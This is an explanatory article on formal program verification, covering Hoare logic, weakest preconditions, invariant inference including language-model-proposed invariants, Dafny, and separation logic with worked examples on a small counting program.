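# The formal methods behind AI verification: what each one proves, how it works and what carried over to neural networks

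## What formal verification proves, and how the field arose

Formal verification uses logic and computation to prove that a program, a circuit or a physical system meets a written requirement in every possible case. Together with formal specification, which means stating the requirement precisely enough to prove anything about it, it makes up the field of formal methods. Pollard (2019) points out in *Verification Techniques for Low-Level Programs* that specifications in practice range from plain English ("This program shall not crash on any input") to texts that a machine can check. A proof needs a specification near the precise end of that range, because it has to be clear which behaviours count as violations.

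Most programmers rely on testing instead. In *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, the British computer scientist Tony Hoare (1969) described how programmers try a program on particular cases, repair what goes wrong, and after enough successes believe that it will always work. But the cases they try can be a tiny fraction of the possible ones. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and at a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about 10²² years. A proof avoids trying every input by reasoning from the program's text, which determines what every run will do.

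### Programs as transition systems

Reasoning about a program mathematically starts with modeling it as a transition system, which consists of a set of states, some marked as initial, and the steps that lead from one state to another. A state is the contents of memory and the current place in the program. A run is a sequence of states that starts at an initial state and follows permitted steps, and a state is reachable if some run arrives at it. A circuit can be modeled the same way, with the contents of its registers as the state and each clock tick as a step.

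Take a very small example, the counting program:

```
x := 0;  y := 0
while x < 100:
    x := x + 1
    y := y + 2
(here y must equal 200)
```

If we count one pass through the loop as one step, we can describe a state by the pair (x, y) alone, because the value of x shows whether the loop has ended. The initial state is (0, 0). Any state with x below 100 has exactly one next state, (x + 1, y + 2). Once x is 100 or more, the program has exited and takes no further steps. A specification is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Here, the requirement becomes the specification that y equals 200 in every reachable state with x ≥ 100.

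That is a safety property, a requirement that something bad never happens. A finite run is enough to refute a safety property, and an input or run that does so is called a counterexample. If the first line set y to 1 by mistake, the run that ends in (100, 201) would be a counterexample. A program that loops forever satisfies this specification trivially, because it never exits with the wrong y. The requirement that the program eventually exits is a separate one. It is a liveness property, a requirement that something good eventually happens. No finite run can refute it, since a program still running after a million steps may stop at the next. The counting program must exit, because 100 − x starts at 100 and falls by one at each step, and the loop ends when it reaches zero.

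The counting program takes no input, so it has only one run, and a single test would answer both questions. If the user types in a number n to use in place of 100, and y must equal 2n at exit, the program has as many possible runs as there are values of n.

### Inductive invariants

The standard way to prove a safety property for runs of any length is induction on the number of steps. The proof uses a condition that holds in every initial state and that every step preserves. Such a condition is called an inductive invariant, and it holds in every reachable state. Hoare justified his treatment of loops in this way. If an assertion is true before the loop and each pass through the body preserves it, it is still true after any number of passes, including zero.

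The obvious candidate, the specification "if x ≥ 100 then y = 200", is true in every reachable state but is not inductive. It holds at x = 99, y = 0, because it places no requirement on y until the loop ends. One step leads to x = 100, y = 2, where the loop has ended and the condition fails. The program never reaches (99, 0), but the induction step cannot use that fact, because the only assumption allowed about the earlier state is that it satisfies the condition.

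A stronger condition succeeds: y = 2x and x ≤ 100.

- It holds at the start, where 0 = 2 × 0 and 0 ≤ 100.
- If it holds and x is below 100, then after one step y + 2 = 2(x + 1) and x + 1 ≤ 100, so it still holds.
- At exit x is at least 100 and at most 100. So x is 100, and y is 200.

Both conditions are needed, because y = 2x alone doesn't rule out an exit at (150, 300), and x ≤ 100 alone doesn't rule out one at (100, 2).

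The pairs that satisfy the full invariant form an over-approximation, a set that contains all the real behaviours and perhaps some impossible ones. Here the impossible ones include (−5, −10). If nothing in an over-approximation violates the specification, no real run does either, so the extra pairs don't affect the proof. The set of all pairs with x ≤ 100 is also an over-approximation, but a tool using it would have to raise a false alarm about (100, 2), which no run reaches.

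The same argument covers the version that takes an input n. The invariant y = 2x and x ≤ n proves y = 2n, but only for n ≥ 0, because for negative n the condition x ≤ n is false at the start. The program does fail for negative n. With n = −1, the loop never runs and y stays at 0, but the specification requires −2. Tests with n = 1, 10 and 1,000 would have missed this error.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

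Finding that invariant took a little thought, and no tool can do that thinking for every program and every specification. This follows from work by the mathematician Alan Turing, who proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it eventually halts. Suppose such a procedure existed. Then someone could write a program that applies the procedure to its own text and does the opposite of the prediction, looping forever if the procedure predicts a halt and halting if it predicts a loop. The procedure would be wrong about this program, so no such procedure exists.

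Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide a property of what programs do, as opposed to how their text looks, unless all programs have the property or none do. The counting program's specification shows why. We can turn any program A into a new program that runs A to the end, then sets y to 1 and exits. The new program violates "y = 200 at exit" if A halts, and satisfies it if A runs for ever, because then the new program never exits. A perfect checker for this one specification would therefore solve the halting problem.

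*Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification* (Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, 2018) restates the theorem for verification tools. A verifier takes a program and an assertion, always finishes, and returns either "true" or "don't know". It is sound if "true" is never wrong, and complete if it returns "true" for every assertion that holds of the program. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a verifier that always returns "don't know" is sound. The paper proves that, for assertions about a program's input and output, a verifier can be both sound and complete only when every assertion it handles is true of all programs or of none.

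The theorem does not rule out proofs about particular programs, as the three lines above show. It also concerns programs with unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states, so a tool could in principle visit them all, but one kilobyte of memory alone has 2⁸¹⁹² possible contents.

Tool builders therefore have to give up full automation, generality or completeness, according to *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021). The main families of methods differ largely in which of these they sacrifice.

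Program logics, which follow the tradition of Hoare, are only partly automated. A person writes the specification and usually the loop invariants, and a solver checks the logical conditions that follow. Proof assistants check each step of a proof while a person directs it. They require even more human work but can express almost any mathematical statement. Development by refinement belongs in the same category as proof assistants. Engineers start from an abstract specification and prove that each more detailed version is faithful to the previous one.

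Model checking is automatic but works only on finite models. It explores every state of the model, and for that model it is both sound and complete. Circuits are already finite, but for most software somebody has to build a finite model, and the guarantee then applies only to that model. SAT solvers and linear programming are also complete for the restricted problems they handle. SAT solvers determine whether some choice of values makes a formula of true/false variables true, and linear programming optimises a linear quantity under linear constraints. SMT solvers extend SAT with arithmetic, arrays and other theories. They always reach an answer for some of these theories, but for others they may give up or never stop.

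Abstract interpretation works automatically on nearly any program and always terminates. It is incomplete because it over-approximates the reachable states, which can cause false alarms like the one about (100, 2). Some tools for systems with clocks, continuous motion or chance handle a restricted class of models exactly, while others over-approximate.

Searches up to a fixed number of steps fit the scheme less well, because they can find an error within the bound but cannot, on their own, prove that a longer run contains none. Urban and Miné require every formal method to be sound, but they concede that many tools are sound only for part of a programming language, or for an idealised version of it that uses exact real numbers instead of the computer's rounded ones.

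### From Turing's routine to certified aircraft

Proofs about programs are almost as old as programs. Turing (1949), in *Checking a large routine*, asked how one can check a routine "in the sense of making sure that it is right". He presented the paper on 24 June 1949 at the Cambridge conference that inaugurated the EDSAC, an early stored-program computer. He compared the task to checking a long addition. Someone given only the final sum has to check the whole addition at once, because of the carries, but if the column totals are also written down, each column can be checked separately. Turing wanted programmers to write down assertions about the machine's state at chosen points, which would serve the same purpose as the column totals and together imply that the whole program was correct.

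Turing's example computed the factorial of n by repeated addition, with one loop inside another. To show that the program stops, he gave a quantity that keeps decreasing as it runs, 2⁸⁰(n − r) + 2⁴⁰(r − s) + k, where r and s count the passes of the two loops and k marks the place in the program. This quantity plays the same role as 100 − x in the counting program. The first term has a larger weight than the second so that its fall outweighs the rise in r − s whenever the outer loop advances. Apt and Olderog (2019), in *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic*, credit Turing with both assertions and termination functions, but note that he did not state invariants for the two loops. Filliâtre's *Proof from Turing's Checking a Large Routine (1949)* supplies them in a version for the modern tool Why3.

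Turing's 1949 text was printed with transcription errors, and a corrected version did not appear until 1984. By then others had rediscovered the method. In 1967 the American computer scientist Robert Floyd attached logical formulas to the arrows of a flowchart, with at least one in every loop, and gave rules for checking that each formula follows from those before it. Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, calls this a rediscovery of Turing's idea, though Floyd himself credited Alan Perlis and Saul Gorn. Hoare's 1969 paper applied the approach to ordinary program text instead of flowcharts, so that a proof could follow the structure of the program. Nearly all later program logics descend from that paper.

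Those proofs needed a person's input at every loop. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in 1981, and independently Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis in 1982, published model checking, which replaced the hand-made argument with an exhaustive search of a finite model. Hardware makers had the most obvious use for it, and a flaw in Intel's Pentium processor gave them a strong motive in 1994. The chip gave wrong results for certain divisions because a lookup table in its divider lacked five entries. Intel estimated that random operands would trigger the fault about once in nine billion divisions, which helps explain why testing missed it. The company took a $475 million charge, and processor companies then invested heavily in verification. Intel has since used formal methods on the execution engine of its Core i7, among other things, and AMD has used a theorem prover called ACL2 on its floating-point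 circuits since the 1990s.

Software companies reacted differently to their own disasters, perhaps partly because a program is much easier to repair after sale than a chip. Hoare (2009), in *Retrospective*, recalled a general belief that some fatal or expensive accident would persuade software managers to use proof. But when a software error destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, the response was more testing, which was reasonable because a test of the faulty code would have exposed the error. In Hoare's account, the industry became interested in proof because of hackers, who exploit weaknesses that no reasonable test plan would uncover. He also thought he had been wrong in 1969 to treat proof and testing as rivals, since each supplies evidence that supports the other.

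Civil aviation is the clearest case of formal methods being used within a regulated process. Aircraft software has to satisfy the international standard DO-178. Manufacturers have traditionally met it through tests and reviews, which account for more than half of the cost of developing the software. In the 2010s a new revision, DO-178C, and its supplement DO-333 allowed formal methods to count towards certification, provided they are sound. Under the standard, a proof about source code carries over to the binary code that runs on the aircraft only if the compilation is certified too.

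Urban and Miné describe a set of tools that together meet these demands. Engineers use Frama-C, a program-logic tool, to verify individual C functions, which partially replaces unit testing. Solvers prove 95% of the resulting proof obligations automatically. These proofs assume that the program contains no invalid pointers or arithmetic overflows. Astrée, an analyser based on abstract interpretation, checks that assumption on whole programs of up to a few million lines, with very few false alarms. CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, then ensures that the results also hold for the compiled binary. Its guarantee applies only if the C language defines the source code's behaviour, which Astrée also checks.

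Hoare died on 5 March 2026, aged 92 (Wolfson College, *Wolfson Emeritus Fellow Professor Sir Tony Hoare Dies*, 2026). When he left industry for a university post in 1968, he expected to spend the rest of his career on the axiomatic method and thought industry would not widely adopt the results until after he retired. He retired in 1999 and reported ten years later that both expectations had come true.

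## Hoare logic, weakest preconditions and the search for invariants

The proof that the counting program ends with y = 200 was an ordinary mathematical argument about pairs of numbers. Hoare's logic replaces such arguments with a few rules that follow the program's text, so a machine can check every step and work out most of them. It cannot always work out the loop invariant, and a lot of later research has gone into finding invariants automatically.

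### Hoare's rules

Statements in this logic, called Hoare triples, have the form {P} S {Q}. S is a piece of a program, and the precondition P and postcondition Q are assertions about its variables. The triple means that if P holds before S runs, and S terminates, then Q holds afterwards. If S is the whole counting program, its specification is {true} S {y = 200}, where the precondition "true" holds for any starting values.

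Five rules are enough for programs made of assignments, sequences, conditionals and loops:

- Assignment: {P[x := t]} x := t {P}, where P[x := t] is the formula P with the expression t in place of every x.
- Sequence: from {P} S₁ {R} and {R} S₂ {Q}, conclude {P} S₁; S₂ {Q}.
- Conditional: from {P and B} S₁ {Q} and {P and not B} S₂ {Q}, conclude {P} if B then S₁ else S₂ {Q}.
- Loop: from {P and B} S {P}, conclude {P} while B do S {P and not B}.
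- Consequence: if P implies P′, {P′} S {Q′} holds, and Q′ implies Q, conclude {P} S {Q}.

The assignment rule works backward from the postcondition, because whatever has to be true of y after y := y + 2 must be true of y + 2 beforehand. So {y + 2 = 200} y := y + 2 {y = 200} holds, and its precondition simplifies to y = 198. In the loop rule, P is the invariant. The consequence rule is the only one that depends on facts about numbers, such as "y + 2 = 200 implies y = 198". Apt and Olderog trace the assignment rule to J. King's doctoral thesis, also from 1969, and the rule for conditionals to a 1971 proposal by Lauer.

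Hoare was careful to state what his rules assume, including that evaluating an expression changes no variable. The assignment rule can also fail with pointers. If x and y name the same memory cell, it yields {y = 5} x := 1 {y = 5}, which is false. Hoare also listed three things a computer might do when a number gets too large: stop, stay at the largest value, or wrap around to zero. If the version of the counting program with an input n runs on 8-bit numbers that wrap around at 256, it ends with y = 144 for n = 200, although a proof that uses ordinary integers gives y = 400.

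A triple can also be true without expressing what its writer meant. Someone might write {true} S {z = x + y} to specify a program that adds x and y, but a program that sets all three variables to 0 also satisfies it. The usual remedy is to name the initial values x₀ and y₀, which the program cannot change, and require z = x₀ + y₀ at the end.

### Partial and total correctness

Because a triple says nothing about runs that never end, it expresses only partial correctness. Hoare's own example shows how much this leaves out. His program divides x by y through repeated subtraction:

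```
r := x;  q := 0
while y <= r:
    r := r - y
    q := q + 1
```

Hoare proved, with no precondition, that x = r + y × q and r is less than y when the loop exits. He knew that when y is 0 the loop runs forever, which makes the triple trivially true. He thought it was probably better, apart from ruling out infinite loops, to prove only that the results are correct if the program finishes, and to let the computer give a warning if it had to abandon a run.

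Total correctness adds the claim that the program terminates. The loop rule then needs a variant, a decreasing quantity of the kind Turing used. It is an integer expression t such that the invariant implies t ≥ 0 and every pass through the loop makes t smaller. For the division program the variant is r, but the proof now needs the precondition y > 0, since subtracting 0 would leave r unchanged. For the counting program the variant is 100 − x, and the condition x ≤ 100 in the invariant ensures that it never becomes negative.

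### Weakest preconditions

Hoare's rules let us check a proof, but they don't specify which intermediate assertions to use. In *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1975) showed how to calculate most of these assertions. For a program S and a postcondition Q, the weakest precondition wp(S, Q) describes exactly those initial states from which S is certain to terminate with Q true. It is called the weakest because every other precondition that guarantees this result implies it.

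For code without loops, the calculation is mechanical. The weakest precondition of an assignment comes from the same substitution as in Hoare's rule. For a sequence, wp(S₁; S₂, Q) = wp(S₁, wp(S₂, Q)), so the calculation works backwards from the last statement. For a conditional with test B and branches S₁ and S₂, the result is "if B holds, then wp(S₁, Q), and otherwise wp(S₂, Q)".

The body of the counting program's loop is x := x + 1 followed by y := y + 2. We can find the weakest precondition for the postcondition y = 2x by working backward through the assignments. Replacing y with y + 2 for the second assignment gives y + 2 = 2x. Replacing x with x + 1 for the first gives y + 2 = 2(x + 1), which simplifies to y = 2x. The condition is its own weakest precondition, so the loop body preserves it.

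Loops are harder because nobody knows in advance how many passes they will take. Dijkstra defined their weakest precondition through a series of conditions H₀, H₁, H₂, ..., where Hₖ describes the states from which the loop ends with Q true after at most k passes. For the counting loop and the postcondition y = 200, H₀ is "x ≥ 100 and y = 200". H₁ adds the state (99, 198), and H₂ adds (98, 196). Together, the conditions in the series amount to "y = 2x if x is below 100, and y = 200 otherwise". A tool could stop at H₁₀₀, which contains the initial state (0, 0). But in the version with an input n, no fixed number of terms covers every n, so somebody has to recognise the pattern. Dijkstra thought that conditionals were reasonably routine to design, whereas a loop required "the invention" of an invariant and a variant.

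### Verification conditions

Once a person supplies the invention, a tool can do the rest. It computes weakest preconditions for the loop-free pieces between annotations, and what remains is a list of logical formulas, the verification conditions. For the counting program, with the invariant "y = 2x and x ≤ 100" and the variant 100 − x, there are five:

1. 0 = 2 × 0 and 0 ≤ 100. (The invariant holds at the start.)
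2. If y = 2x, x ≤ 100 and x < 100, then y + 2 = 2(x + 1) and x + 1 ≤ 100. (The body preserves it.)
3. If y = 2x, x ≤ 100 and x is not below 100, then y = 200. (The specification holds at exit.)
4. If y = 2x and x ≤ 100, then 100 − x ≥ 0. (The variant has a lower limit.)
5. If y = 2x, x ≤ 100 and x < 100, then 100 − (x + 1) < 100 − x. (Each pass reduces the variant.)

The formulas in this list contain only arithmetic and no program code. The tool passes each one to an SMT solver, which searches for integers x and y that make it false. No such integers exist for any of these formulas, so the proof is complete.

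### What the rules can prove

The logic itself must be proved sound, because any proof that uses a faulty rule is worthless. In *Soundness and Completeness of an Axiom System for Program Verification*, Cook (1978) proved that a version of Hoare's rules is sound for a small language with loops and non-recursive procedures. He found that published rules for procedure calls usually contained technical bugs. Earlier versions of his own paper had them too, and he discovered some only by attempting the proof.

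Hoare's rules would be complete if they could prove every true triple, but they can't prove even {true} x := 0 {x ≠ 1}. The assignment rule gives the precondition 0 ≠ 1, and the rules alone can't prove that 0 differs from 1. Adding axioms for arithmetic solves this case, but logicians had already shown in the 1930s that no list of axioms a machine can recognise proves every true statement about whole numbers.

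Cook's theorem separates reasoning about programs from reasoning about arithmetic. It assumes an oracle that correctly answers every question about the underlying arithmetic. It also assumes that the assertion language is expressive, which means that for any program and precondition it has a formula for exactly the states in which the program can end. Under these assumptions, Hoare's rules can prove every true partial-correctness triple about the programs in Cook's language. This is called relative completeness because it takes the truths of arithmetic as given. If we can't find a proof of a true triple, the cause must be the arithmetic or a poor choice of invariant, since no program rule is missing.

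The proof also shows how to obtain a suitable invariant for any loop. A later argument by Edmund Clarke, one of the inventors of model checking, takes as the invariant the set of states from which the loop, if it terminates, ends with the postcondition true. For the counting program, this is the formula that came out of Dijkstra's series, and it is inductive. The language of arithmetic can express such a set for any loop, but only by encoding whole computations as numbers. Apt and Olderog call the resulting formulas unnatural, and such formulas would be of little use to a solver. The theorem therefore guarantees that an invariant exists, but not that it is practical to use.

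Clarke also found in 1979 that relative completeness has a limit. It extends to recursive procedures, where Hoare's rule allows the proof of a procedure's body to assume that the calls inside it already meet the specification. But no sound and relatively complete set of such rules exists for a language that combines five features, all present in ALGOL 60 and Pascal:

- procedures that take other procedures as parameters;
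- recursion;
- static scope, in which a name refers to the variable declared in the surrounding text and not to one belonging to the caller;
- global variables inside procedures;
- procedures declared inside other procedures.

His argument is a variation on the halting problem. He restricts the variables to a finite set of values, which makes the oracle's questions decidable. The triple {true} S {false} is true exactly when S never terminates, because no final state satisfies "false". If the rules were sound and complete, a machine could list all proofs and so eventually find every program that never terminates. By running programs on their finitely many inputs, it could also find every program that terminates on some input. The two searches together would decide whether any given program ever terminates. But programs with all five features can simulate a machine with an unlimited queue,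 using the chain of unfinished procedure calls as storage. The halting problem for such machines is undecidable. Clarke claimed that dropping any one of the features would remove the obstacle, but he proved only the case without static scope. Langmaack and Olderog later found an error in his argument for programs without global variables.

### Guessing invariants from data

For ordinary loops, then, the practical problem is to find an invariant that is simple enough for a solver to check. Some methods, which belong to model checking and abstract interpretation, calculate one from the program. Others guess one from examples and then check it. The counting program's first three states, (0, 0), (1, 2) and (2, 4), are enough to show how guessing works.

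Daikon, a tool by Michael Ernst and colleagues, runs the program, records the values of its variables, and reports the properties that held every time. It tries simple patterns, such as bounds and linear equations. The three states fit y = 2x, x ≤ 2 and y ≤ 4. The two bounds hold only because the record stops early, and the next state, (3, 6), violates both. *Quokka* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) points out that such reports are unsound by themselves, because other runs may behave differently.

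Houdini, an algorithm for filtering candidate invariants, removes the accidental ones. It assumes all the candidates at once, asks a solver whether each holds at the start and after one more pass through the loop, discards those that fail, and repeats until nothing fails. Suppose the candidates are y = 2x, x ≤ 2 and y ≤ 4, together with x ≤ 100 and y ≤ 100, whose constant comes from the program text. In the first round, the step from (2, 4) to (3, 6) eliminates x ≤ 2 and y ≤ 4. The candidate y ≤ 100 survives, but only because y ≤ 4 was among the assumptions. In the second round, the step from (50, 100) to (51, 102) eliminates it. In the third round nothing fails, and the remaining pair, y = 2x and x ≤ 100, is the invariant the proof needs. Houdini always finishes, because every round but the last removes at least one candidate from a finite list. But it can't add candidates, so it would have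 failed here if y = 2x had been missing.

ICE learning can use failed checks to propose new candidate invariants. A learner proposes an invariant, and a teacher, usually an SMT solver, checks initiation, preservation and exit. *LimICE* (Fan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three kinds of example that the teacher returns when a check fails. A positive example is a state that the invariant must include, and a negative example is one that it must exclude. An implication example is a pair of states in which the first leads to the second in one pass through the loop, so the invariant must either exclude the first or include both.

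Suppose the learner has the three recorded states as positive examples and proposes the specification itself, "if x ≥ 100 then y = 200". Preservation fails, and the teacher returns the pair (99, 0) and (100, 2). The learner then proposes y = 2x, which excludes (99, 0) and so agrees with the pair. The exit condition fails at (150, 300), which becomes a negative example. The next proposal, y = 2x and x ≤ 100, passes all three checks.

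The teacher needs to return pairs because a failure of preservation does not show whether the invariant should exclude the first state or include the second. In the pair above, the right repair was to exclude the first state, which the program never reaches. If the learner had proposed x ≤ 2, the teacher could have returned the pair (2, 4) and (3, 6), and the right repair would have been to include the second state. A teacher that always labelled the first state as negative would force the learner to exclude states that the program does reach.

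### Proposals from language models

A language model can replace the learner. It has been trained on a great deal of code and can often recognise what a loop is for, which a method that works only from numbers cannot do. Its mistakes waste time but do not lead to false proofs, because a sound solver rejects wrong invariants. The invariant must also be useful, which is the harder requirement. Wei and colleagues give the example of a loop after which x must differ from 700. The invariant x > 0 is correct but does not rule out 700. The invariant "x leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7" does, because 700 leaves remainder 0.

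Their benchmark measures usefulness directly. It contains 866 C programs, averaging 52 lines, from SV-COMP, an annual competition for software verifiers. Each of nine language models proposed one invariant per program, at the start of a loop. UAutomizer, a leading conventional verifier that can also find invariants unaided, then checked in parallel whether the proposal is an invariant and whether the program's assertion follows if one assumes it. A proof requires both checks to succeed. The time limit included the model's response time.

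GPT-5.2 did best, with UAutomizer confirming its invariants for 710 programs, compared with 342 for the small model Llama-3.1-8B. The gain over UAutomizer alone was much smaller. GPT-5.2's proposals led to proofs or refutations for 21 more programs with a 60-second limit, but only one more with a 500-second limit. Drawing eight proposals and keeping the one with the fastest result raised these figures to 25 and 3.

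The researchers examined 50 cases from the three best models in which the verifier ran out of time. Only seven of the invariants were wrong. In 23 cases the model had repeated the program's assertion exactly or almost exactly, which added no information for the proof. Nine invariants were trivial, such as simple bounds, and five were strong but still too hard to check. In the remaining six cases the program's own assertion was false.

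Besides speeding up verification, models can help with programs that a verifier fails to solve alone. GPT-5.2's invariants led to 24 solutions on a separate set of programs, chosen because UAutomizer could not solve any of them in ten minutes. The small gain at 500 seconds is probably due partly to the choice of programs, since a strong verifier can eventually solve many of the 866 without help.

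Systems that give the model smaller tasks have reached higher success rates, though mostly on easier programs. LimICE uses a model only to generate small conditions, such as y = 2x, and a search procedure combines them to build the invariant one part at a time. If the model fails, a conventional ICE learner supplies what is missing. Fan and colleagues report that LimICE solved 349 of 367 problems with linear arithmetic and 47 of 50 with nonlinear arithmetic. Most of the linear problems come from a collection whose programs average 18 lines and have a single loop. On Code2Inv, an older benchmark, *Loop Invariant Generation* (2025) reports that OpenAI's reasoning models and an SMT solver together solved every problem.

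### What users have to write

Current tools still leave much of this work to the programmer. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the version of the counting program with an input looks like this:

```
method Count(n: int) returns (y: int)
  requires n >= 0
  ensures y == 2 * n
{
  var x := 0;
  y := 0;
  while x < n
    invariant y == 2 * x && x <= n
    decreases n - x
  {
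    x := x + 1;
    y := y + 2;
  }
}
```

"Requires" introduces the precondition, "ensures" the postcondition and "decreases" the variant. The program has four lines of annotation for six lines of ordinary code. Dafny can often guess a variant this simple, but it relies on the user to provide the invariant. Frama-C for C programs and Verus for Rust programs require similar annotations. Urban and Miné note that users of such tools also have to write contracts for internal functions, which no outside specification covers, and sometimes add ghost variables, which exist only to make the proof easier.

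When a proof fails, the user has to find out whether the program is wrong, the invariant is false or too weak, or the solver gave up on a true formula. Contracts limit how far the effects of a change spread. When Dafny verifies a method, it relies on the contracts of the methods it calls and does not look at their bodies, so a programmer who rewrites a body but keeps its contract does not have to repair the callers' proofs.

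Small language models that run on a programmer's own computer can now write some invariants. King and Koutavas (2026), in *Learning from Mutants*, took Dafny programs with correct invariants and damaged the invariants in 26 ways, for example by deleting a clause or shifting a bound by one. They then trained small models to restore the original invariants with the help of Dafny's error messages, and to write missing invariants from scratch. On 472 test programs without their invariants, the best version of Gemma-4-E4B wrote invariants that Dafny accepted for 50.8% of the programs, up from 8.1% before training. Qwen3.5-4B improved from 9.3% to 53.6%.

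## Splitting large proofs: separation logic and refinement

The invariant y = 2x and x ≤ 100 describes everything the counting program stores. An operating system has thousands of lines of code and many linked data structures, and one formula about all of them would be too long to work with. Separation logic divides the proof by region of memory, so the proof of each procedure involves only the memory cells that procedure uses. Refinement divides the proof by level of detail, from a short abstract specification down to the code.

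### Why pointers break Hoare logic

Without pointers, Hoare logic lets us reuse a small proof in a larger setting. If {P} S {Q} holds and S assigns to no variable in R, then {P and R} S {Q and R} also holds. This reuse fails, as the assignment rule does, when two names are aliases, meaning that they refer to the same memory cell. We write [x] for the contents of the cell whose address is in x. The triple {[x] = 0} [x] := 2 {[x] = 2} is true, but adding "[y] = 0" to both the precondition and postcondition makes it false if x and y are aliases. Técnico Lisboa's *Software Specification* gives a similar example.

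A proof can rule out aliases explicitly, but this takes many extra clauses. The computer scientist John Reynolds, in his slides *An Introduction to Separation Logic*, considers a program that reverses a linked list by moving its nodes one at a time to a second list. The invariant must state that no node is reachable from both lists. To show that the program leaves a third list unchanged, the invariant needs another clause about that list. Keeping ten lists separate means ruling out shared nodes for 45 pairs. After every write to memory, the prover must also re-establish every fact about memory, including facts unrelated to the write. *Uniqueness is Separation* (2026) calls this the frame problem, a name borrowed from early AI research, where it meant the difficulty of describing an action without listing everything it leaves unchanged.

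### The frame rule

Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed separation logic around 2000 to avoid these clauses. It adds two kinds of assertion to Hoare logic:

- x ↦ v, read "x points to v", describes a region of memory with exactly one cell, whose address is x and whose contents are v. If the contents don't matter, we write x ↦ –.
- P * Q, read "P and separately Q", is true of a region that splits into two parts with no cell in common, one satisfying P and the other Q.

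The assertion emp describes a region with no cells. The operator * is called the separating conjunction. Its two sides describe parts of a region that share no cells, so x ↦ 0 * y ↦ 0 implies that x and y are different addresses, and x ↦ 0 * x ↦ 0 is always false.

The triple {P} S {Q} also becomes stricter. When S starts in a region that satisfies P, it must not touch any cell outside that region, except cells it allocates itself. The precondition must therefore cover S's footprint, meaning every existing cell that S uses. For a single write, the footprint is one cell: {x ↦ –} [x] := v {x ↦ v}.

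The frame rule extends such small triples to larger memories:

From {P} S {Q}, conclude {P * R} S {Q * R}, provided that S assigns to no variable that appears in R.

R describes cells outside the footprint, so S cannot have changed them. The side condition is needed because * separates memory cells but not the program's variables. For example, {emp} y := 0 {emp} is true, but without the side condition we could add y ↦ 3 to both sides and conclude that y still points to the cell containing 3, although y now holds a different address. *An Algebraic Glimpse at Bunched Implications and Separation Logic* (2017) cites researchers who prefer to treat variables as resources too, which makes the side condition unnecessary.

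The program [x] := y; [y] := x links two cells into a ring. We can prove {x ↦ 0 * y ↦ 0} [x] := y; [y] := x {x ↦ y * y ↦ x} as follows:

1. The rule for a single write gives {x ↦ 0} [x] := y {x ↦ y}.
2. The frame rule with R = (y ↦ 0) gives {x ↦ 0 * y ↦ 0} [x] := y {x ↦ y * y ↦ 0}.
3. The rule for a single write gives {y ↦ 0} [y] := x {y ↦ x}.
4. The frame rule with R = (x ↦ y) gives {x ↦ y * y ↦ 0} [y] := x {x ↦ y * y ↦ x}.
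5. Hoare's sequence rule joins steps 2 and 4.

Both commands write to memory and assign to no variable, so the side condition holds each time.

The frame rule also applies to whole procedures. *Separation Logic* (O'Hearn, 2019) gives the example of a recursive procedure that deletes a binary tree, with the specification {tree(r)} deletetree(r) {emp}. For the call that deletes the left subtree, the root and the right subtree are the frame, so the proof can use the specification unchanged. Without the frame rule, the specification would have to list what the procedure does not change.

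### Concurrent programs and Iris

Separation also simplifies proofs about threads that run at the same time. In O'Hearn's concurrent separation logic, {P₁ * P₂} S₁ ‖ S₂ {Q₁ * Q₂} follows from {P₁} S₁ {Q₁} and {P₂} S₂ {Q₂}, provided that neither S₁ nor S₂ assigns to variables that the other's proof relies on. The symbol ‖ means that the two run in parallel. The two writes above can run in parallel because each needs only its own cell, and the proof doesn't have to consider their order.

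Threads that communicate need a way to pass cells to each other. In one of O'Hearn's examples, a thread allocates a cell and puts its address in a shared buffer, and another thread takes the address out and frees the cell. Once the address is in the buffer, the first thread's assertion is emp. Here emp means that the thread owns nothing and may not access any cell, not that memory is empty, since the cell still exists. If the thread tried to write to the cell again, the proof would fail, as it should, because the other thread may already have freed it.

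This transfer of ownership made it hard to prove the rules sound. O'Hearn tried in 2001 and 2002 without success. Stephen Brookes proved them sound in 2004, and the two shared the 2016 Gödel Prize.

Later logics also handle threads that write to the same cell without a lock. The most widely used is Iris, which researchers at MPI-SWS and Aarhus University released in 2015 as a library for the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq. Suppose a cell starts at 0, two threads each add 1 to it in one indivisible step, and we want to prove that it ends at 2. Neither thread can own the cell, so Iris places it in a shared invariant that the cell contains a + b. Here a and b are "ghost" variables, which exist only in the proof and record what each thread has added. The first thread owns half of a, the second owns half of b, and the invariant owns the other halves. Changing a ghost variable requires both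 of its halves, so only the first thread can change a.

A thread may use the invariant during a single indivisible step if the invariant holds again afterwards. The first thread adds 1 to the cell and raises a from 0 to 1 in the same step. When both threads have finished, their halves show that a = 1 and b = 1, so the cell contains 2.

*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) lists more than twenty verification projects built on Iris. The best known is RustBelt, which proved that Rust's type system safely contains the unsafe code in the language's standard library.

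### Infer and bi-abduction

All these proofs start from specifications that a person has written, and a company with millions of lines of code has few of them. The program analyser Infer calculates specifications itself through bi-abduction. Given an assertion A, which describes what is known before a command, and an assertion B, which describes what the command needs, the tool looks for two missing pieces that make this implication true:

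A * anti-frame ⟹ B * frame

The anti-frame is the memory that the command needs but A lacks, and the frame is the part of A that the command doesn't use. Given the two-cell program without a precondition, the tool starts with emp. The first write needs x ↦ –, so the anti-frame is x ↦ – and the frame is emp. The tool adds x ↦ – to the program's precondition, and x ↦ y holds after the write. The second write needs y ↦ –, which becomes the next anti-frame, with x ↦ y as the frame. The result is {x ↦ – * y ↦ –} [x] := y; [y] := x {x ↦ y * y ↦ x}. This is more general than the triple we proved by hand, because the cells no longer have to contain 0.

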